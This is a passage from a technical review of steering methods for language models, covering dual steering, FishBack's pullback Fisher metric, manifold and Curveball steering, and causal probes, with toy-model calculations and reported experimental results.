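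The proof depends on the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. If we minimized D(P_λ ‖ P_λ₀) instead, the weight on the concept term would be the pair mass after steering, m(λ). Moving probability out of the pairs would reduce this weight, so changing the concept would add less to the divergence. Park and colleagues use this to explain why steering in a straight line through λ-space moves probability to neutral tokens, since such a line minimizes the KL divergence in this reversed order.

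The assumptions of the second part are stricter than they look. Factorizable predictions have the same logit difference for every pair. This can hold at every point of a hyperplane that doesn't pass through the origin only if the step between token vectors is the same for every pair. The log-odds of the concept are then the dot product of λ and that step, so β must equal the step and b must be zero. The only probe that satisfies the theorem exactly is therefore the 2023 concept direction, in the special case where all the steps also have the same length. The toy model meets this condition with β = (2, 0), but a real model will not.

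### Computing the path

Dual steering has a simple formula for φ, but running the model requires λ. Park and colleagues avoid inverting the dual map by following the path in small steps. A small change Δλ changes φ by approximately Cov[γ | λ]Δλ, so a step along β in dual coordinates requires solving Cov[γ | λ]Δλ = εβ, where ε is small. Their algorithm repeats four operations:

1. Compute the prediction at the current λ and the covariance of the token vectors under it.
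2. Add a small constant α to the diagonal (this α is unrelated to the factor for a word pair).
3. Solve (Cov[γ | λ] + αI)v = β.
4. Move λ a short, fixed distance in the direction of v.

The second operation includes a constant because φ can't move along β forever. φ is an average of token vectors, so it can't leave their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. In the toy model, the path from (0.36, 0.12) along (1, 0) meets the edge between "queen" and the neutral token at (3.08, 0.12), where the probability of "queen" would be 0.76 and that of the neutral token 0.24. Dual steering can approach these values but can't raise "queen" above 0.76.

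A confident prediction can be close to the boundary before steering begins. If only "father" and "uncle" have noticeable probability, the token vectors vary almost entirely along the line between those two words. They have almost no variance in the direction from "father" to "mother", so the equation without α has no numerically usable solution.

Adding α makes the equation solvable but also mixes in some Euclidean steering. Along a principal direction of the covariance with variance s, the component of the solution v is β's component divided by s + α. This is nearly the dual step when s is much larger than α, and nearly β/α, a Euclidean step, when s is much smaller. In the "father" and "uncle" example, the steps are almost Euclidean at first and become dual once female words have gained some probability.

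Park and colleagues measured this by computing the cosine between β and the actual change in φ at each step. For dual steering, the cosine rose over the first few steps, then fell as the path neared another part of the boundary. It was lower throughout for Euclidean steering.

The constant also makes the step depend partly on the choice of coordinates again. Wang and colleagues prove that with a fixed α, changing the vectors' units changes the step's direction, and that setting α in proportion to the matrix's variances prevents this. Sadeghi and Becker added a similar constant to the covariance of internal vectors and had to adjust it between models because the scale was about 0.01 in LLaMA and 4,000–7,000 in Gemma. Park and colleagues tuned α and used 0.005 for both of their models.

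The remaining difficulty is cost. Gemma-3-4B has about 262,000 tokens and, by the paper's count, about 2,000 dimensions, so computing the full covariance takes on the order of a trillion multiplications per step. Park and colleagues use two shortcuts:

- They keep only the 20,000 most likely tokens at each step. They compared the approximate and exact matrices along a steering path, using the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries. With 20,000 tokens, the error was zero to four decimal places.
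- They solve the equation by the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of the covariance matrix with a vector and never forms the matrix itself. Twenty iterations are enough.

Together these reduce the work to roughly 800 million multiplications, plus computing the logits. This is practical for research but far more work than the causal method, which inverts one matrix and then reuses the same steering vector for every context.

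In the same comparison, the exact covariance matrix had a size of 0.20 at the start of the path, while the matrix αI has a size of about 0.22 in 2,000 dimensions. The constant α is therefore not a negligible correction, and the steps remain close to Euclidean in the many directions where likely tokens hardly vary.

### The causal steering vector as a first step

Dual steering and the causal method both multiply a direction by an inverse covariance matrix. They differ in how they weight the tokens. At λ = 0, every logit is zero and every token has the same probability, so Cov[γ | λ] equals Cov(γ), the covariance that Park and colleagues used in 2023. If we start there, set α to zero and use the concept direction as the probe, the first dual step is

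v = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W,

which is the causal steering vector. The two methods therefore agree for a model that has no idea which token comes next. The causal method keeps the covariance from this point for every context and every steering strength, while dual steering recomputes it as the prediction changes.

There is a parallel in what the two vectors minimize. For a small displacement u, the KL divergence is approximately

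½uᵀCov[γ | λ]u,

or half the variance of the logit changes when each token counts in proportion to its probability. Among displacements that raise the probe's score by a given amount, the dual step minimizes this variance. The causal steering vector minimizes the variance with all tokens counted equally.

A compromise is to use the model's own probabilities but compute the covariance only once. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, do this at the final layer. They search for a vector to add at each position of the generated text to increase a reward, such as a score for answer quality, rather than using a probe to steer towards a concept. They subtract a penalty based on the formula above, with the covariance averaged over texts from the unsteered model. On preference and coding tasks with four models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters,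 their method achieved the highest average reward in six of seven settings. Diversity and coherence were comparable to those from generating several answers and keeping the best.

Entesari and colleagues warn that the formula is accurate only for small displacements. In the toy model, it predicts a KL divergence of 0.22 for one step of (1, −1) from the starting point, but the true value is 0.47. For two steps, it predicts 0.89 instead of 4.32. The neutral token has almost no probability at the start, so the initial covariance gives little indication that this token will become dominant. A method that keeps the initial covariance can miss such a token, while one that recomputes the covariance can adjust as the token gains probability.

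### The dual solution in the toy model

The toy model satisfies every assumption of Theorem 3.1, so dual steering without α gives the lowest possible off-target KL at each concept probability. It starts from (−1, −1) in the direction (1, −1.01), almost the same as the causal steering vector. When the concept probability reaches 0.50, the path is at (0, −2.58) and its direction has turned to (1, −3.8). The off-target KL there is 0.13, only slightly below the causal vector's 0.15.

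The difference becomes large at a concept probability of 0.88:

| Method | Context vector | P(queen) | P(neutral) | Off-target KL | King/king |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the raw concept direction | (1, −1) | 0.02 | 0.96 | 3.54 | 0 |
| Add the causal steering vector | (1, −3) | 0.05 | 0.94 | 2.80 | −2 |
| Dual steering | (1, −11.06) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.10 | −10 |

The last column is a logit difference, which was −2 before steering. Dual steering makes "queen" the most likely word, while the other two methods leave its probability at 5% or less. But it also makes "King" about 3,000 times less likely relative to "king", although the aim was to change only gender. The total probability of the capitalized words falls from 12% to 0.003%, which accounts for 0.98 of the 1.10 off-target KL that remains.

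This happens because dual steering along (1, 0) keeps the second coordinate of φ at 0.12. Before steering, almost all of it came from "King" and "Queen", whose second coordinate is 1. Afterwards, it comes from the neutral token, which has a second coordinate of 0.5 and a probability of 0.24. The method preserves an average of the token vectors, and different sets of words can produce the same average.

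The aims of the 2023 and 2026 papers therefore conflict in this model. At this concept probability, only the context vector (1, −3) keeps King/king at −2, and it gives the neutral token 94% of the probability. Steering can hold the neutral token down only by changing the odds of capitalization. A real model has thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to satisfy both aims, but steering it also has to leave many more concepts and neutral tokens unchanged. The dual solution has lower off-target KL here, but a user who needed correct capitalization might not prefer it.

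### Data and probes for the experiments

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B with four concepts: changing a verb to its third-person, "-ing" or past form, and changing English to French. They took 10,000 texts from C4, a collection of web pages, and computed context vectors for the first 256 tokens of each. They kept the contexts in which the model gave high probability to words from one side of a concept, and divided them into training and test sets. The contexts on the two sides were not matched pairs.

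In the MetaCLIP-2 experiments, the caption provided the context vector, images took the place of tokens, and the softmax gave a probability for each image. The images were photographs from the standard COCO collection and generated pictures of coloured shapes. The concepts included dog⇒cat, carrot⇒broccoli and yellow⇒green.

For each concept, they built two probes from the training contexts:

- The primal mean difference is the average λ of the target contexts minus the average λ of the base contexts.
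- The dual mean difference is the same calculation with φ in place of λ.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) gives a condition under which a mean difference is the right direction. It models the vectors with and without the concept as two Gaussian clouds, each with identity covariance, so the log ratio of their densities rises fastest along the difference between the means. If the clouds share some other covariance S, the best coefficients for a probe are S⁻¹ times that difference. A mean difference can therefore be a mediocre probe when the context vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. In these experiments, both mean differences separated the test contexts well.

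The primal mean difference is a difference between context vectors, so it has the right type to add to λ but not to φ. The dual mean difference has the right type to add to φ instead. Park and colleagues tried both probes with both steering methods, but their main figure uses the dual mean difference, which puts Euclidean steering at a disadvantage.

### Results against Euclidean steering

Both methods brought the concept probability close to 1. At the same concept probability, dual steering kept more probability on the pairs, had a lower off-target KL and changed the ranks less. Park and colleagues report that this held across the language and image concepts and with either probe. They present the results as curves averaged over contexts and don't give a single number for the size of the improvement.

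For the text about what it costs taxpayers "to build and", dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates" without first raising the probability of "to". For the caption "a photo of one cat", Euclidean steering towards dogs made a picture of a cat and a dog together the most likely image at intermediate strengths. Dual steering moved probability from the cat to the dog, and from a cat with a bicycle to a dog with a bicycle.

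Dual steering is designed to minimize off-target KL, so a good score on it is less surprising than a good score on an unrelated measure. Pair mass and rank change are closely related to off-target KL. None of the three measures checks the odds for a particular separable concept, and dual steering did badly on those odds in the toy model.

Euclidean steering with the primal mean difference kept the pair mass nearly constant for several concepts, so its off-target KL was low. Park and colleagues explain that this happens when almost all the probability starts on the pairs and every word in the pairs has a higher dot product with the steering direction than any neutral token. Neutral tokens then can't gain probability, because their logits rise more slowly than those of the words in the pairs. The toy model violates this condition because its neutral token has the highest dot product. The test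 contexts favour the first part of the condition, since the researchers chose contexts with a high pair mass.

These good results came from the primal mean difference, the probe that can legitimately be added to λ. Part of dual steering's advantage in the main figure may therefore come from the mismatch between Euclidean steering and the dual mean difference. But even with the primal mean difference, Euclidean steering could change the ranks of off-target words considerably when the KL divergence was low, so Park and colleagues still consider dual steering more robust.

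### The probe assumption in practice

The theorem assumes that all context vectors with the same probe score have the same concept probability. Park and colleagues checked this by comparing steered context vectors with those of ordinary test contexts. At the same score, the vectors from dual steering usually had a lower concept probability, so the assumption fails for both mean differences.

The error is in the expected direction because dual steering minimizes the total change in the prediction over the hyperplane, including the intended change in the concept. If the concept probability varies across the hyperplane, the method can lower the KL divergence by choosing a point where the concept has changed less. The researchers compared methods at the same concept probability, so this doesn't count as an advantage. But dual steering is no longer guaranteed to have the lowest off-target KL,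 and the evidence for it in real models is empirical.

In these experiments, Park and colleagues compared dual steering only with Euclidean steering, so they didn't establish whether dual steering improves on the causal steering vector, Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄. A direct test would compare that vector with dual steering along γ̄, in the same contexts and at the same concept probabilities. This would be straightforward because the list of more than 300 pairs already supplies the concept directions.

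## Steering at intermediate layers with the output's geometry

The causal inner product and dual steering both apply to the context vector λ, which comes out of the model's last layer. Researchers usually steer earlier, by adding a vector to the internal vector h at an intermediate layer. Attention can then carry the change to later positions in the text, whereas a change to λ directly affects only one prediction. But the remaining layers also stretch and mix the added vector, so a step with few side effects at the last layer may have many at an intermediate one.

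FishBack, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, carries the Fisher information matrix back to the layer where the steering takes place.

### Carrying the KL cost back

Let f be the function that the remaining layers compute, so that λ = f(h). Its Jacobian J is a matrix of slopes: the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of λ rises with coordinate j of h. A small step δ in h changes λ by about Jδ. A small change u in λ has a KL cost of about ½uᵀHu, where H is the Fisher information matrix, Cov[γ | λ]. Substituting Jδ for u gives

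D(P_before ‖ P_after) ≈ ½δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ.

Wang and colleagues call G the pullback Fisher metric. The probe has to go back through the same layers. If β is a probe for λ, the step changes its score by β·Jδ = q·δ, where q = Jᵀβ. The cheapest step that raises the score by ρ minimizes ½δᵀGδ subject to q·δ = ρ. By the same argument as for dual steering, Gδ must be a multiple of q at the minimum. This gives

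δ = ρG⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q).

At the last layer, J is the identity and the formula gives the first step of dual steering. At an earlier layer with an invertible J, G⁻¹q equals J⁻¹H⁻¹β, which the remaining layers map to H⁻¹β. FishBack therefore computes the change in h that would produce the dual step in λ. In a real network the match is only approximate, because J may be nearly singular and changes as h moves.

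We can add an earlier layer to the toy model. Suppose the remaining layers keep the first coordinate of h and add it to the second, so that h = (−1, 0) becomes λ = (−1, −1). With the gender probe β = (1, 0), q is also (1, 0). Three choices of matrix give three different steps:

| Matrix used at the earlier layer | Step in h | Change in λ | Change in queen/king | Change in King/king | Predicted KL |
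|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (add q) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | +2 | +2 | 0.43 |
| H, not carried back | (1, −1.01) | (1, −0.01) | +2 | +0.99 | 0.27 |
| G | (1, −2.01) | (1, −1.01) | +2 | −0.01 | 0.22 |

Using H at the wrong layer removes only half of the effect on capitalization. Wang and colleagues made the same comparison in real models. At equal concept probability, H caused a median of 1.35 to 2.72 times as much off-target KL as G at the four layers they tested in GPT-2 Small, and 1.41 to 3.56 times as much in Qwen3-8B. In Llama-3-8B the difference was not statistically significant. At the early and middle layers of the two larger models, the steps from H were almost parallel to q (cosines of about 0.95), so they were little better than adding q.

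This is evidence against using the final-layer formula unchanged at an earlier layer. Wang and colleagues did not use dual steering at the last layer as a baseline, so their result is not evidence against it.

### When the cheapest step is also the cleanest

The formula minimizes the total change in the prediction, including the intended change. The proof that it also minimizes off-target change assumes, as with dual steering, that the probe is correct and that predictions are concept-factorizable, meaning every word pair has the same log-odds. Wang and colleagues call the second condition separability.

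Separability can hold at the starting point and fail along the path. For example, suppose the steps for two pairs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and steering moves λ along the line (t, 2t). The log-odds for the pairs are then t and 2t, which are equal only at t = 0.

The experiments also measure less than the theorem covers, because they use the narrower off-target KL, which compares only neutral tokens with one another. Wang and colleagues justify this by saying that the concept's words have low probability in their test contexts. But they selected those contexts by Park and colleagues' rule, which requires the words to have a combined probability of at least 0.7.

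### Computing the step in a large model

GPT-2 Small has 768 coordinates per internal vector, so Wang and colleagues could compute J and G exactly. The 8-billion-parameter models have 4,096, and computing J in full would take thousands of passes at every step. For these models, they never construct G. They compute its product with a vector v in three stages:

1. Run the remaining layers on h plus and minus a tiny multiple of v, and use the difference to estimate Jv.
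2. Multiply by H, using only the 1,000 most likely tokens.
3. Multiply by Jᵀ through backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training.

Applying this to 70 random vectors and refining the result gives the 50 strongest directions of G, and the method solves for the step within those directions. It keeps J fixed over the 30 steps of a steering path but updates H and q. The first calculation takes about as much compute as 280 partial forward passes for each context. A fixed steering vector, once built, needs no such calculation.

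The experiments also depart from the theory by testing a modified step instead of the exact optimum. The solution G⁻¹q can point so far from q that the concept hardly changes, so Wang and colleagues fix the cosine between the step and q at 0.3 for GPT-2 Small and 0.5 for the larger models. They take the rest of the step from the part of the solution orthogonal to q. In the larger models, the original solutions had median cosines of 0.68 to 0.87 with q, so fixing the cosine at 0.5 turned the steps further from q than the formula recommends.

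### FishBack's results

The tests used the three verb-form concepts from the dual-steering experiments. Each concept had 50 contexts per layer in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B, and 100 in Qwen3-8B. Every method steered towards concept probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A case counted only if both methods being compared reached the same probability in the same context.

The baselines add fixed directions. CAA uses the average difference between contrasting texts, ActAdd uses the difference between two prompts, and ITI, ReFT and Representation Surgery fit their interventions to examples. Each table entry gives the median ratio of the other method's off-target KL to FishBack's, the interquartile range in brackets, and the share of cases that FishBack won. Figures for the larger models cover their early and middle layers.

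| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 (0.81–3.03), 69% | 2.22 (0.88–5.66), 69% | 1.77 (0.94–5.19), 71% |
| ActAdd | 6.52 (2.32–30.89), 94% | 3.50 (1.63–10.98), 85% | 2.93 (1.38–8.47), 85% |
| ITI | 2.01 (1.11–5.59), 80% | 3.08 (1.05–7.91), 78% | 3.61 (1.37–9.44), 88% |
| ReFT | 2.67 (1.36–8.52), 87% | 2.20 (0.89–5.60), 71% | 1.93 (0.94–5.87), 70% |
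| Representation Surgery | 1.97 (1.16–4.99), 81% | 2.75 (1.06–7.07), 77% | 2.11 (1.00–5.72), 75% |
| Best baseline in each case | 1.25 (0.75–2.63), 64% | 1.64 (0.75–4.35), 64% | 1.49 (0.89–4.29), 67% |
| Same method with G = I | 1.30 (1.03–1.82), 80% | 1.79 (0.90–5.13), 70% | 2.45 (1.38–4.84), 87% |

FishBack had a lower median than every baseline, but the spreads were wide. CAA, the simplest strong baseline, did better than FishBack in about three out of ten cases.

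The last row, a Euclidean ablation, isolates the contribution of the geometry. It still recomputes q for every context and step, but moves straight along q. In GPT-2 Small, FishBack's advantage over this ablation was smaller than its advantage over any of the five baselines, so much of its advantage over the baselines may come from fitting the direction to each context, which they don't do, rather than from G. The rows cover different cases, so we can't calculate the exact shares by dividing one ratio by another.

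The restriction to cases where both methods succeeded matters most for Qwen3-8B, where the ablation reached only 23–36% of its targets, depending on the layer, compared with 68–75% for FishBack. The ratio of 2.45 therefore describes a minority of cases. ActAdd reached 13% of its targets at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small.

At the deepest layers tested in the larger models, about three quarters of the way through, the advantage nearly disappeared. Wang and colleagues ran a separate significance test for each concept and competing method, including the ablation:

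| Model | Layer | Significant advantages for FishBack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 10 of 16 |
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 14 of 16 |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 | 16 of 18 |
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 18 of 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 15 of 17 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16 | 10 of 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 24 | 1 of 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 15 of 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 | 2 of 18 |

They attribute the decline to G becoming more even. If G were a multiple of the identity, FishBack and the ablation would take the same step. In Qwen3-8B, G's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest measured variance, fell by a factor of 40 between layers 6 and 27. But in Llama-3-8B, the condition number was about 4,000 at both layers 16 and 24, while the number of significant results fell from 10 to 1, so unevenness alone doesn't explain where the method works. GPT-2 Small, whose G remained very uneven throughout,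 had its most consistent results at the deepest layer.

### Predicting the saving in advance

We can also calculate the benefit of using G before steering. For a step δ, the predicted KL divergence per unit of squared change in the objective is δᵀGδ / (q·δ)². Dividing its value for δ = q by its value for the FishBack direction gives the factor by which the FishBack direction should reduce this divergence. In the toy model, the factor is 0.43/0.22, or about 2.

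*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested this prediction on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, at three depths and with three steering objectives. Across 3,515 measurements, the median ratio of the measured saving to the predicted one was 0.967. This agreement is stronger evidence for the formula than a list of cases where the method did better, because the formula predicts the size of each saving in advance. The prediction became less accurate for larger interventions, with the average ratio falling from 0.92 to 0.86 and then 0.76 across the three sizes tested.

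Picozzi also recomputed the direction after every step, as Wang and colleagues did. For the same change in the objective, the paths that used G accumulated 11 to 127 times less KL than the Euclidean ones. These figures can't be compared directly with FishBack's much smaller gains over its ablation, because Picozzi added up the KL between successive complete predictions and used the solution for the step without fixing its cosine with q.

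The September paper also addresses why the geometry should come from the output. Picozzi gave ten models the same 200 sentence openings, measured the distance between each model's predictions for every pair of openings, and compared how the models ranked those distances. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for predictions and 0.62 for internal vectors at a middle layer. Invertible changes to the internal coordinates lowered the correlation for internal vectors but left the one for predictions unchanged, as the algebra requires. Models that predict the same text accurately must give similar predictions, so some of the agreement is unsurprising. The result supports using the output as a common basis for comparing models, but it doesn't show that a steering vector from one model would work in another.

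### Why the same vector can fail in another context

G gives the size of the change in the output, but a large change may have nothing to do with the concept. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, separated the two in October. They measure a concept by the total probability P of a set of words that express it. Let r be 1 for those words and 0 for all others. By the softmax rule, a small step δ changes P by approximately the covariance between r and the changes in the logits, weighted by the current probabilities. Any covariance is a product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

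change in P ≈ √(δᵀGδ) × √(P(1 − P)) × correlation.

The three factors are capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity is the standard deviation of the logit changes, and its formula contains the same G as FishBack. Responsiveness is the standard deviation of r. It is small when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain. Alignment is positive when the logits of the concept's words tend to rise more than other words' logits.

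In the toy model, the factors for the effect of the gender steering vector (1, −1) on the total probability of "queen" and "Queen" start at 0.67, 0.32 and 0.97, and their product is 0.21. After two steps they are 1.02, 0.22 and −0.87, and their product is −0.20. The sign changes because the neutral token has most of the probability by then.

Shafran and Geva measured the factors for 50 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and compared the top and bottom quarters of cases for each factor. When the other two factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. The formula already implies some reduction for small steps. The experiment shows that the pattern also holds for steps of practical size, though the percentages depend on the cutoffs for high and low.

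When they calculated the best direction for each concept separately in different contexts, the directions for the same concept were nearly orthogonal in early layers. In most of the models, their cosines stayed below 0.2 even in later layers. A direction taken from one context kept only 10–40% of its alignment in another, and less than 10% in early layers. A concept can therefore have one fixed direction among the output token vectors and still require different steps at an intermediate layer, because J and the current probabilities depend on the context.

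### Fitting curves to internal vectors

Other researchers estimate the geometry from examples of the model's internal vectors. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the internal vectors for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For days of the week, the curve is a loop. To steer from Monday to Thursday, manifold steering replaces the internal vector with successive points on the curve, while linear steering uses points on the straight line between the same endpoints.

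Along the curve, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday. Along the straight line, it tended to jump between days that are not neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve to the model's normal answer distributions and measured how far each path strayed from it. On weekdays, months, letters and ages, the straight paths strayed 2.8 times as far as the curved ones on average. Part of this advantage results from the method, because the curved path passes through average vectors from ordinary prompts, which should produce ordinary answers.

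They then searched for internal vectors that would make the output follow its own curve. The resulting paths resembled the curve through the internal vectors more than straight lines did, although the match for ages was only moderate. This is better evidence that the two curves are related, because the search started from the output.

Manifold steering aims for intermediate answers that look like ones the model would normally give, which makes sense for ordered concepts such as weekdays. Unlike FishBack, it doesn't try to minimize the effect on unrelated words. It also requires labelled examples and advance knowledge of whether the answers form a loop or a line. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removed both requirements by training a network to arrange internal vectors according to the distances between the model's outputs. For small changes, the squared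 distance it uses is a quarter of the KL divergence, so the method approximates a quantity closely related to G, restricted to the answer words and a single category for all other tokens. Its paths stayed closer to normal outputs than the baselines did for weekdays and months, but not for letters or ages.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for steering behaviours that have no natural order, such as power-seeking. The method converts internal vectors into features that include products of two or three coordinates, adds the difference between the class averages of those features, and converts the result back. Because the conversion is nonlinear, the direction and length of the step in the original space depend on the starting point.

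Raval and colleagues motivate the method by measuring how curved the space of internal vectors is. They trained autoencoders, which compress vectors into a short code and reconstruct them, and compared distances along the reconstructed surface with straight-line distances between the codes. They took ratios other than 1 as evidence against a linear geometry. But the ratio alone doesn't establish curvature, because a linear decoder that doubled every length would give a ratio of 2.

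The steering results are more direct evidence. On multiple-choice questions, Curveball raised the probability of the power-seeking answer by 47 percentage points in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, compared with 16 for linear steering. Curveball outperformed linear steering in seven of the eight combinations of model and behaviour. These figures are for each method's largest effect and don't compare side effects at equal strength.

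### Tests on longer text

FishBack's experiments and both studies of ordered concepts measure only the next token. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect a trait such as sycophancy to appear in the output less directly than a weekday does. FishBack's matrix has the same limit because J describes how a change in h affects one prediction. Shafran and Geva extend the calculation by computing a separate Jacobian for each later position and adding the effects.

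They also tested steering on generated text. They averaged G over many contexts and positions, kept its 128 strongest directions, and trained ordinary probes restricted to the span of those directions. They used these "causal probes" to steer the models as they continued 16 neutral openings for up to 50 tokens. A language model scored each text for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept. The median combined score was 17% higher than for unrestricted probes in Llama and 118% higher in Gemma, with Mistral and Qwen in between. The restriction lowered the probes' median accuracy at detecting concepts from 93.8% to 90.4%. However, the restricted probes often did no better than the plain difference between average vectors, so the method mainly corrects a weakness of probes.

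Curveball's advantage did not carry over reliably from multiple-choice questions to free text. When a language model rated open-ended responses for humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness, Curveball beat linear steering in three of eight cases, lost in four and tied in one. For rudeness in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Curveball raised the score by 26 points out of 100, while linear steering raised it by 86.

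Picozzi measured side effects over sequences but did not judge newly generated text. Each steering vector came from four prompts and used G averaged over four reference prompts to protect the model's behaviour on them. In all 24 combinations of model, objective and strength, the vectors shifted eight unseen prompts in the intended direction on average. On fixed continuations of the reference prompts, they caused about a sixth to a third as much KL divergence as Euclidean vectors. This test used the same prompts that supplied G. The model also did not generate the continuations, so an early change in wording could not affect later text as it would in normal use.
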